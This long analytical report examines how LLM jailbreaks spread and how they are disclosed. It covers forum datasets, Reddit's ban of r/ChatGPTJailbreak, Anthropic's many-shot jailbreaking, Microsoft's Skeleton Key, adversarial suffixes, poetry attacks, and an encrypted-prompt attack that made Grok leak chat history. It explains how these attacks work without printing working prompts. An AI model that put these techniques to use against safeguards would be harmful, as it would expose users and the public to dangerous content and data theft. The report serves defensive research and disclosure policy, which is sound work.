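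Votes on Jailbreak Chat, the website where Alex Albert collected prompts, come a little closer to measuring demand. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from 2023 and tracked the votes for 76 prompts. They used the votes to simulate which prompts people would have used each day. Half of the simulated users chose prompts by total votes, and the other half by how quickly a prompt was gaining votes. This is a sensible way to generate test data, but the resulting curves show use only under the assumption that people choose prompts this way.

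The same problem affects their finding that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own predictions kept the miss rate very low. If real jailbreaks behave like this, most new prompts must closely resemble old ones, as widespread copying would produce. However, about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset are repeated draws from those 76 texts with different harmful requests attached, so some of the slowness comes from how the dataset was built.

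The collection also misses many of the prompts in circulation. Six Discord servers from a public directory can't represent private groups in general, especially those that asked members to keep prompts private. The public counts are incomplete too, because the researchers extracted only 176 prompts from 163,549 r/ChatGPT posts, since a post needed the right tag and format to qualify. This may be why their jailbreaks from that forum begin only in February 2023.

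Shen and colleagues do not relate any rise in posting to press coverage. The outside events they consider are OpenAI's updates. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released more capable versions with stronger safeguards, which suggests that prompt writers were adapting to the model. Longer prompts were not reliably more effective, though (correlation 0.156, p = 0.257).

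### What conversation logs and later studies add

Logs of real conversations record what people typed, so they avoid the main weakness of forum data. Piet and colleagues produced a rough estimate of how common jailbreaks are while collecting harmless prompts for their dataset. They took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot. To remove any jailbreaks, they ran each prompt through a model from the company Mistral and read the 1,200 that drew a toxic reply. They found 54 jailbreaks, or about one prompt in 365.

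This is probably an undercount, because a jailbreak that failed against Mistral's model would have been missed. WildChat's users may also differ from ordinary ChatGPT customers. The study dates from 2025, but the prompts are from February to December 2023, so the estimate can't show whether attempts have become more common since then.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers far more material, about 2.2 million logged conversations. Its researchers found negligible differences in complexity among successful jailbreaks, failed ones and normal conversations. Where the data allowed comparison over time, users' messages stayed about as complex as before, but the chatbots' replies became less toxic, which the researchers attribute to better safeguards.

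That explanation is reasonable, but the study identifies jailbreaks loosely, by toxicity scores. An abusive rant can score high without involving a jailbreak, and a politely worded request for malware can score low. Less toxic replies could also mean that users were asking for different things. Prompt complexity stayed flat, though, which is some evidence against the idea that ordinary users were being drawn into an arms race of ever more elaborate prompts.

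*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 forum posts from December 2022 to November 2025. It used software to find recurring topics and tracked how common each one was. One category combines jailbreaking with discussion of content policy, so it would include complaints about refusals as well as shared prompts.

Dai and colleagues argue that people post about what seems novel or provokes strong feelings. They suggest that posts about programming, for instance, became less common because programming with ChatGPT had become routine or because the discussion had moved to specialist forums. Either could happen with jailbreaks, so a fall in posts would not show that people were using them less. The researchers also left out deleted and removed posts, so if moderators became stricter about jailbreaks, the data would show a decline even if people were posting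 about them as much as ever.

Membership of r/ChatGPTJailbreak did grow, from about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues described it in 2023 to more than 229,000 by December 2025, a seventeenfold increase. But ChatGPT's audience also grew enormously over that period, and membership totals tend to accumulate because people who lose interest often don't leave. Much of the increase could have come without any rise in the share of ChatGPT users who try jailbreaks.

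Some evidence suggests that jailbreak sharing now happens on more platforms, including less public ones. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes work by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats on social media. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios said that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem in which each platform has its own role. He said people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X, though he called his view of X more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. IT Brew gives no counts for any platform, so its account is better evidence that sharing has spread across platforms than that it has moved from public forums to private ones.

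Sharing may also have shifted towards collections run by well-known individuals. Jailbreak Chat, a site run by one person, became a standard place to look for prompts, although it supplied only 79 of the 1,405 in JailbreakHub. These figures are from 2023, so they cannot show whether personal collections later took over from forums.

### Reddit's ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

On 18 December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and users complained that they had received no warning. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the only reason Reddit gave in its notice was a violation of Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. At about the same time, X was changing its terms to prohibit jailbreaking and other prompts intended to override safety controls, with the new terms due to take effect on 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb saw a coordinated effort by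 the major platforms, but the only evidence it offers is the timing.

The site also reported that Discord servers were filling up with displaced Reddit users and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. Such displacement of the forum itself is plausible, since Discord was already a major source of jailbreaks in 2023, but the article appeared within hours of the ban and gives no figures or source for the claim. It doesn't show what share of the 229,000 members moved, or whether those who did kept using jailbreaks.

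The ban could have made it harder for casual users who relied on Reddit to find current prompts. Committed users who moved to invitation-only servers would have become harder for developers to watch. The "Anarchy" prompts show how long a family of jailbreaks can stay on Discord before it appears elsewhere.

The closure also offers an unusual way to test the effect of publicity, because it removed a large public source of prompts. OpenAI could search its logs for the wording of the forum's prompts and compare their use, and the total number of jailbreak attempts, before and after 18 December. If only use of the forum's prompts fell, users had probably switched to others. A fall in total attempts would suggest that easy access had encouraged people to try. The comparison would need to allow for the Christmas holidays, when students and office workers use chatbots differently, and for the change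 in X's rules four weeks later.

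## Many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key: telling other developers first

The forum users who traded DAN and its successors gave OpenAI no warning. In 2024 Anthropic and Microsoft each found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, told other developers about it privately, and then published it. Both companies described the techniques in detail but disclosed much less about whom they had warned, how early, and what the recipients did. Readers need that information to judge whether the warnings helped.

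### How Anthropic disclosed many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an AI assistant complying with harmful requests, to get the model to comply with a real one. The technique depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's blog post announcing the technique, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models.

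Cem Anil, a researcher at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, had the idea for *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) and led the project. The paper reported that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but the comparison across companies used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, which are very different from requests for weapons instructions. Some co-authors worked at Stanford and Harvard, so a few people outside Anthropic knew about the technique before any formal warning.

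Before publishing its post and paper on many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, Anthropic confidentially shared the details with "many" researchers at universities and competing companies and added mitigations to its own systems. Anthropic did not name the recipients, date the briefings or report any replies. Neither document shows whether competitors had months or only a few days to prepare, or whether any of them had a fix ready.

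The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, may have helped with the warnings. In its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum said it had helped notify researchers at other member companies about "several jailbreaking vulnerabilities" that Anthropic published. Many-shot jailbreaking is an obvious candidate, but the Forum did not name it.

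### Why Anthropic published

Anthropic gave four reasons for going public:

- It wanted a fix as soon as possible and hoped that more researchers would work on one.
- It had already told many people in confidence, and it wanted developers to get used to sharing exploits openly.
- The attack was simple, and researchers had already studied short versions of it, so other people would probably find it soon.
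- Models of the time did not, in its view, pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

The likelihood of independent discovery matters most for copycat misuse, but a technique simple enough to rediscover is also simple enough to copy. Anil and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users could easily adopt many-shot jailbreaking. They judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweighed the risk of wide adoption, partly because few organisations were yet using models in high-stakes settings such as defence and healthcare. They did not estimate the size of the benefits or the risk.

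Anthropic called the jailbreak "not trivial to deal with" and hoped that publicity would speed up work on a fix. The developers it had warned privately were therefore hearing about a problem that Anthropic had only partly solved.

The argument about catastrophic risk applied to early 2024. In June 2026, the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that the cyber capabilities of current models posed credible risks to critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A developer that found a similar jailbreak today would need a different argument for publishing it.

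### What the 61% to 2% result measured

Anthropic announced that one mitigation had cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The test was narrower than this suggests. The researchers added text before and after the incoming prompt, warning the model that someone might be trying to jailbreak it. They tested this against a prompt with 205 examples, using only requests in the deception category, and apparently on Claude 2.0, the paper's default model. Another defence, which put examples of refusals before the prompt, lowered the rate only to 54%.

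Anil and colleagues left for later work whether the warnings would make the model less useful in ordinary conversations. Anthropic did not say whether it had deployed this defence, and it was still studying the trade-offs, including for its new Claude 3 models. The 2% is therefore a promising laboratory result, but it does not measure how often the attack succeeded against Anthropic's products in April 2024.

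Training the model to resist the attack worked less well, and the mathematics shows why. The researchers found that the attack strengthens with the number of examples, *n*, according to a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value on the left means a more successful attack. *C* sets how hard the attack is to begin with, *α* sets how quickly extra examples make it easier, and *K* is a floor. Training raised *C* but left *α* roughly where it was. If *K* is zero, an attacker can cancel the improvement by multiplying the number of examples by

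$$\left(\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and training doubles *C* (both figures are invented). The attacker then needs four times as many examples to get back to the original odds.

The researchers accepted that this could be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But the longest windows had grown about 250-fold since the start of 2023, and combining the technique with other jailbreaks let it work with shorter prompts. Anthropic could have stopped the attack by shortening the window again, but customers would have lost the ability to use the long documents they wanted it for. The targeted training runs used attacks with at most ten examples, so they are better evidence of a trend than of what happens with full-length attacks, and the researchers did not rule out that a different kind of training would work.

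### Why many-shot jailbreaking was hard to copy casually

The basic form of the attack requires access through an API, the interface programmers use to send text to a model. Anil and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history. A copier therefore could not just paste a prompt into a free website, as DAN's users did, and would have had to set up developer access and write some code, which most curious readers will not do.

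Length was another obstacle. The researchers tested prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens, more than 100 times the JailbreakHub average and too long to share in a screenshot. Anyone copying the attack would also need many harmful questions and answers, which the researchers produced with an internal model that had no safety training. An attacker who already has a model that will write harmful answers has less need for a jailbreak, unless the target model is much more capable.

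These obstacles would not slow down a professional programmer, and a single shared script would remove most of the work for everyone else. The researchers' remark about API access also applied only to the basic form of the attack. The obstacles make it unlikely that many-shot jailbreaking spread as DAN did, among people trying it for fun, but they are much weaker protection against a small number of competent criminals.

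### How Microsoft disclosed Skeleton Key

Skeleton Key asks a model to add to its safety guidelines instead of dropping them, so that it answers any request and adds a warning if the content is harmful. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, found it by chance. He said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024) that he was asking Meta's Llama 3 about its instructions one Sunday night when he noticed that it would change them on request. He assumed that the flaw was limited to Meta until the same approach worked on models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic.

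Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven affected models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft said all seven models complied fully with requests on subjects from explosives to self-harm. It did not give the number of attempts or say whether the answers were accurate, so its results are harder to assess than Anthropic's.

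Skeleton Key mostly failed on GPT-4. The exception involved a setting that programmers can reach but most chat products don't offer, so casual copying would have been difficult there too. A short request in ordinary English worked on the other models, so Skeleton Key is much closer to DAN than to many-shot jailbreaking in how easily people could share it.

The technique became public in stages.

| Date in 2024 | What Microsoft did |
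|---|---|
| April to May | Tested the technique on other companies' models |
| May | Described it briefly at Build, its developer conference, as "Master Key" |
| 19 June | Released the podcast in which Russinovich explained how it worked |
| 26 June | Published the full post under the name Skeleton Key |
| Before "publication", date not given | Told the affected companies |

The month of the talk comes from Russinovich's remark that Google's AI search recommended putting glue on pizza a few days after it. The CyberWire's notes to the podcast link to a May 2024 article about that incident. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* gives the date of the full post.

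### Whether the warning came before the Build talk

It is unclear whether Microsoft warned the other companies before Build. If "before publication" refers to the post of 26 June, Microsoft could have told them after Russinovich presented the technique at Build, and its account of the sequence would still be accurate. On the podcast, he explained the method in enough detail for a listener to try it but did not mention telling the other companies.

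Testing began in April at the earliest, so the other companies had at most about 12 weeks' notice of the full post and less than two months' notice of the talk. The dates don't set a minimum, and the companies may have had no notice before the talk. This matters because the talk came roughly a month before the post. By 7 June, the blog post *Inside AI Security with Mark Russinovich* (kurtsh, 2024) was recommending the session to readers as security training. A company that first heard from Microsoft in June would have been vulnerable to anyone who had picked up the idea at Build.

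An independent intermediary would have made the advance warnings easy to check. When CERT/CC handled two other jailbreaks in 2025, it recorded the date it notified each company and published any reply. Its entry shows it notified Anthropic and Google on 6 March and received no statement from either. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft published a similar record for the jailbreak it discovered.

### What Microsoft fixed and what it released

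Microsoft protected its own customers first. It used Prompt Shields, a filter that looks for attacks in incoming text, to detect Skeleton Key on the models it managed in Azure, and it updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. Prompt Shields existed before the Skeleton Key tests began. *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024) had reported on it on 29 March. Having a general filter probably let Microsoft respond faster, but the company did not publish a success rate from before or after the change.

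The other six companies' responses are unknown. Microsoft said it helped them work out mitigations "as needed" but did not report the outcome. Dark Reading pointed out that administrators would still have to update their models to benefit from other vendors' fixes. People could also download Llama 3 and run it on their own machines, and a filter in Azure did not protect copies running elsewhere. Skeleton Key added little, though, where users could already remove the safeguards.

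Microsoft's post on Skeleton Key showed an example of the attack, and the company added the technique to PyRIT, its toolkit for testing AI systems. Security teams, and anyone else with the toolkit, could then test products straight away. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft did not weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk of misuse. In an earlier post about Crescendo, a different jailbreak, Microsoft had treated it as inevitable that more researchers would find and publicise such techniques, and had promised to keep updating its products.

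Russinovich also told the podcast that susceptibility to jailbreaks is inherent in today's models and "can't be fixed". He had tried Crescendo on the major models over the Christmas holidays, and in June he said they were all still susceptible. If he is right, an embargo that lasts until a permanent fix exists would never end. A warning can still give developers time to build a detector, so the useful length of an embargo depends on how long that takes.

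### What followed publication

Journalists quickly reported on both techniques. SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic researchers detail how 'many-shot jailbreaking' can manipulate AI responses* (2024) on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Some coverage made many-shot jailbreaking sound easier to use, or better tested, than it was. Live Science's headline, *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier than you think*, named two chat services, although the basic attack did not work through a chat window. The article also listed Google's Gemini among the models on which the technique worked, but Anil and colleagues had left Google out of their comparison because its models did not supply the probabilities they needed.

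Skeleton Key received similar attention, including from SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details 'Skeleton Key' AI Jailbreak Technique*. ITPro and Security Boulevard described Microsoft's example, so their readers could learn the method without opening the original post. Tangermann, in *One Key to Rule Them All*, recalled that OpenAI had shut down a different publicised ChatGPT jailbreak within hours earlier that year. Developers sometimes respond quickly to a public report, so a quick fix after an advance warning doesn't prove that the warning was necessary.

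Evidence of copying is much thinner. The JailbreakHub data end before either technique was public, and the jailbreak category in the r/ChatGPT study by Dai and colleagues is too broad to distinguish the two. ITPro and Security Boulevard reported no misuse of Skeleton Key, but they were covering its announcement, when a copied attack would hardly have had time to come to light. None of these sources was a search for misuse of the two techniques, and even a search that found none would not show that none occurred.

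Incident databases also need careful reading. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents and hazards, has an entry titled *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024). The entry records Anthropic's announcement, with an AI-generated summary, and does not describe an attack on anyone. A researcher who counted such entries as misuse would find that publicity leads to harm only because the database had logged the publicity.

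The developers themselves could do better, because both techniques leave unusual traces. A many-shot prompt is extremely long and repetitive, and after a successful Skeleton Key attack, the model adds a warning to answers it would normally refuse to give. A company with stored conversations could count both patterns before and after publication, along with total jailbreak attempts to check whether users had merely switched from other techniques. Anthropic and Microsoft included no such counts in their announcements, and most of the relevant data did not exist yet.

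The extra harm in 2024 may have been small. In May, Security Boulevard reported, the UK's AI Safety Institute found that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and that some gave harmful answers even when no one tried to get round their safeguards. Attackers already had many easy options, so they gained little from another. This supports Anthropic's decision to publish, but it also means that a warning about a single technique could not have prevented much misuse.

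### The techniques against newer models

Follow-up research on many-shot jailbreaking has been mostly defensive. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) combined extra training with cleaning up the incoming text. Each helped somewhat, and together they greatly weakened the attack while the model continued to perform well in ordinary conversation and at learning from harmless examples. These results are more encouraging than those of the original paper, which Panickssery also worked on. However, the two researchers were still urging developers to build such defences into their training, which suggests that the problem had outlasted the warning by at least a year.

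However, when Anil and colleagues attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones needed fewer examples. The attack exploits a model's ability to learn from material in the prompt, and larger models tend to be better at this. Without new defences, later models should therefore have become more vulnerable.

It is uncertain whether either technique still works on models from 2025 and 2026. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They observed that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex methods, which suggests that simple published techniques have become less useful, at least against Claude. But they measured how well jailbroken models perform, so their averages cannot show how often an old technique still gets through.

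Zhu and colleagues' main finding makes any surviving jailbreak more worrying. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. They advise developers not to count on jailbroken frontier models giving muddled answers, though developers could hope for this in 2024.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

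Anthropic and Microsoft each arranged their own warnings to other developers in 2024. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement that gave them a standing channel for such warnings. They can use it to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. A prompt that only gets a chatbot to write insults would presumably not be covered.

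The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, testing models, detecting misuse and creating training data to close known safety gaps. These limits address the risks that a company reporting a jailbreak will reveal how its own model works and that competitors exchanging technical information will run into antitrust law.

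The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had shared vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. A repository is more useful to a developer than a description of one technique because it provides many examples to train a classifier on. By May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared, how quickly, or which products had changed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since companies would share less if every report became public, but the Forum could publish totals and response times without exposing any technique.

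Four of the six companies whose models Microsoft found vulnerable to Skeleton Key belong to the Forum, but Mistral and Cohere do not. As of early 2026, the Forum's agreement covered only members, so Microsoft would have to contact those two separately if it made the same discovery under those terms. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

The agreement also lets members share jailbreaks that nobody intends to publish. This keeps a technique from copycats as long as outsiders don't find it themselves, but it also leaves independent researchers, smaller developers and the public unable to check whether anyone fixed it. The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from mandatory incident reports to governments, arguing that companies will hold back if telling a competitor can trigger a legal duty. Meserole told Congress that companies also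 need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share.

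## How researchers outside the laboratories have disclosed jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not cover academics, security firms or hobbyists who find a jailbreak. They have to find someone at each affected company who will read a report, and decide what to publish if nobody answers. Four cases between 2023 and 2026 had very different outcomes.

| | Automated attack, July 2023 | Poetry study, November 2025 | Encryption attack, August 2026 | Pliny the Liberator, July 2026 |
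|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies told | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All nine, according to the researchers | xAI, but not Google | Unknown |
| Notice before publication | A few days at most | Not stated | 11 weeks | Unknown |
| What the finder withheld | Little; the code is public | The poems | The working prompts | The jailbreak, reportedly |
| Reply to the finder | None reported | Anthropic only | xAI acknowledged the report | Unknown |
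| Fix | None confirmed | Google said it was updating its filters | None for Grok; Gemini improved, cause unknown | Unknown |

### A few days' notice, then the code

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the search for strings of text that make a model more likely to answer a forbidden request. The strings they developed on Vicuna, an openly available model, also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

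The New York Times (2023) reported that Zou and colleagues told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods "earlier in the week". They submitted the paper on Thursday 27 July, so the companies had a few days' notice at most. The researchers still released the code and some of the jailbreak strings.

That was perhaps long enough for the companies to block those particular strings, and Zou and colleagues expected some of them to stop working. But anyone with the code could produce more. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that there was "no obvious solution". Experts had tried and failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems. As with Skeleton Key, a longer embargo would mainly have given the companies time to build a detector.

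The researchers said they had warned the companies that hosted the large closed models. They did not mention warning the developers of Pythia and Falcon, two open models the strings also affected. A warning could not have protected copies people had already downloaded.

### The poems that only Anthropic answered

The Italian poetry study came from Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and the company DexAI. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 hand-written poems on 25 models from nine companies. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to every poem and GPT-5 nano to none.

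*Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025) reports that the researchers contacted all nine companies before publishing and offered them the full dataset. By 1 December, only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study. *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (Bertuzzi, 2025) dates publication to 20 November. Neither article gives the date of the warning, but because it came before publication, the other eight companies had at least 11 days to reply, so short notice alone doesn't explain their silence.

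The companies whose models were most vulnerable were among those that did not reply. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite 1,200 standard test requests as verse, the attack success rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% on DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% on Google's, but only from 2.1% to 5.2% on Anthropic's.

In eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), Helen King of Google DeepMind said the company was "actively updating" its safety filters to look past the artistic form of a request. This was the closest any of the nine developers came to reporting a fix, but the statement included no before-and-after figures. In May 2026, well after the warning, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* tried to explain why literary jailbreaks remained effective.

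### One encryption attack, two companies

In August 2026 the security firm Adversa AI described an attack that encrypts instructions so that a safety filter cannot read them but the model can recover them. According to the firm's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), in tests on two chatbots the attack made Grok leak the chat history of a user who had only asked it to summarise a web page, and made Gemini produce content that its safeguards normally suppress.

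Adversa AI reported the attack to Grok's developer, xAI, on 3 June and also submitted it to xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and did not respond when the firm followed up on 4 and 10 August. The firm published its findings on 20 August, having reproduced the attack on Grok the day before.

SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported that xAI had not responded. Adversa AI's version is more credible, because the firm took part in the exchange and the acknowledgement slightly weakens its complaint. RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), relaying a report by The Register, stated that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, declined to comment.

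Adversa AI did not tell Google about the Gemini attack, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August, the attack still worked much less often on Gemini, though Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both. The other chatbot's developer had received a report but had not fixed the vulnerability after 11 weeks. This difference is weak evidence against warning developers, since the attacks on the two chatbots differed and Google may have acted for unrelated reasons.

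All of these results come from Adversa AI, which sells a product to stop such attacks and promotes it in the same post. SecurityWeek repeated the findings and did not report any testing of its own.

### Pliny the Liberator's claimed embargo

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a jailbreaker known for publishing openly. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it launched a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in them. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) reported that Pliny announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it to OpenAI. The models were also open, so a private report would have had limited value.

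On 24 July 2026 he reportedly said that he was holding back a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period, which would be a notable change from his record. But neither his original statement nor any independent test, developer's response or later release has been found. It is also unclear which companies he told, if any.

A jailbreak announcement that withholds the prompt, like Pliny's, is hard to use as evidence because others can't test the claim. Without publishing the prompt, Pliny could let a trusted third party run it and confirm the result. Until that happens, the claim is unverified and a poor test of whether embargoes work.

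### Where a researcher can send a report

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the terms, which require researchers to get the company's approval to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit findings for grading against criteria they cannot see. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, model answer, finding and communication.

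Developers have good reason to require some confidentiality, since a participant who published early could give the public a working weapons jailbreak. But these programmes' terms do not clearly let a researcher tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. The automated attack and the poems both worked on models from many companies, so a researcher who had submitted either to one programme might have been unable to warn the other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 does let researchers report them to other companies.

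Some researchers decide the terms are not worth accepting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. They also relay Anthropic's warning that a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

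Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which handle conventional flaws such as access to other users' accounts. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could flag a particular answer but had nowhere to describe the method behind it. xAI asks people to email reports about model behaviour. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of weapons instructions, and received only an automated reply.

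This boundary is awkward for attacks like Adversa AI's, which used one technique to both steal chat histories and produce forbidden content. Security programmes normally accept reports of the first, but many exclude reports of the second. Being in scope did not help much either, as Adversa AI could not get a date for a fix even though xAI had a bounty programme.

Testing can also put researchers at legal risk. Trying to draw out harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect ordinary security researchers may not clearly apply where a programme excludes jailbreaks. Developers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help someone sue for negligence. This could explain why some emails go unanswered, but so could overstretched safety teams.

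Researchers could report a jailbreak once to an intermediary such as CERT/CC instead of approaching each company separately. FLARE-AI, which researchers from six universities released in July 2026, sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. Shayne Longpre and colleagues had argued in 2025 for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a shared system for distributing reports. Developers are still not obliged to respond, as CERT/CC's 2025 notices to Anthropic and Google showed.

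Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies about a jailbreak at once, under a limited embargo. It would also grade severity, pay finders and publish how long each company took to fix its models. Publishing those times would put some pressure on slow companies without revealing the jailbreaks. But the clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks in one place, so a thief who broke in could do more damage than one who stole a single researcher's notes.

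### What open release achieved

People who favour open release argue that a company fixes a jailbreak faster once the public knows about it. The poetry study offers some support, because Google left the researchers' private warning unanswered but later promised to update its filters when it replied to the press. In the case of the encryption attack, no fix was visible 11 weeks after the private report, but it is not clear whether publication made xAI act any faster. Gemini's improvement shows that a company may also act without a report or any publicity.

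Publicity can also bring in outside researchers. Zou, Wang and colleagues credited the 2023 release of *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with starting a "gold rush" of research into both jailbreaking and defence. They had an interest in that account, which appears on the website of Gray Swan AI, a security company run by one of them. The release also helped people who wanted to build attacks, so the amount of new research doesn't show how much safer the models became.

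Open release has a clearer advantage for checking results. Anyone with the skill could run the 2023 code and see whether it worked. Outsiders cannot do the same with the Italian poems, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. Bisconti and colleagues write that Claude models gave unsafe answers to 45–55% of the hand-written poems, but their results table lists 10%, 35% and 45% for the three models tested. The researchers also used other AI models to judge most answers, and counted a willing reply to a harmful request as unsafe even if it contained no useful instructions.

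Withholding the poems did not prevent all independent work, because other people could write their own. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied the idea to Portuguese within about a month. Such a study can show whether the general finding holds, but not whether the original 62% was right.

Another argument for openness is that attackers may already know the technique, in which case secrecy mainly hurts defenders. The Indian Express reported that some people hoard new jailbreaks, so a lack of public discussion does not prove that nobody is using one. But the academic researchers' claims of novelty weaken this argument. Zou and colleagues called theirs the first automated method for jailbreaking language models, and DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) described the poetry weakness as previously unknown. If these descriptions are accurate,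 publication probably told most attackers something new. The argument fits the encryption attack better, since Adversa AI acknowledged that the attack built on earlier cipher research and on a data theft method that another researcher had been demonstrating since 2023.

### What withholding protected

The main argument for withholding jailbreak prompts is that using a ready-made one takes no skill. For example, running the code from the 2023 release took some technical knowledge, but anyone could paste one of the published strings into a chatbot until the company blocked it. Withholding the strings would have put the attack beyond many casual users, even with the code online.

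Withholding the prompts did much less to protect against copycats in the case of the poetry technique. The researchers published only a harmless poem about baking, and in Wired's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) they called the attack poems too dangerous to share. They added that the method was "probably easier than one might think", which was a reason for caution but also means that copycats could manage without the originals. By May 2026 The Indian Express had printed a line from one of the attack poems. eWeek reported that the researchers' lab was planning a public challenge, hoping that experienced poets would write more sophisticated ones.

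The hand-written poems may still have been worth withholding. They succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 43% for the machine-written poems. The two sets contained different requests, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much skill mattered.

Withholding prompts made more sense for the encryption attack, because several technical steps have to work together and a curious reader probably could not carry it out without the finished prompts. But Adversa AI explained the steps in some detail, so a capable programmer could probably rebuild the attack. The firm judged that defenders needed the explanation, and since xAI had not fixed Grok, other companies' security teams had a practical use for it.

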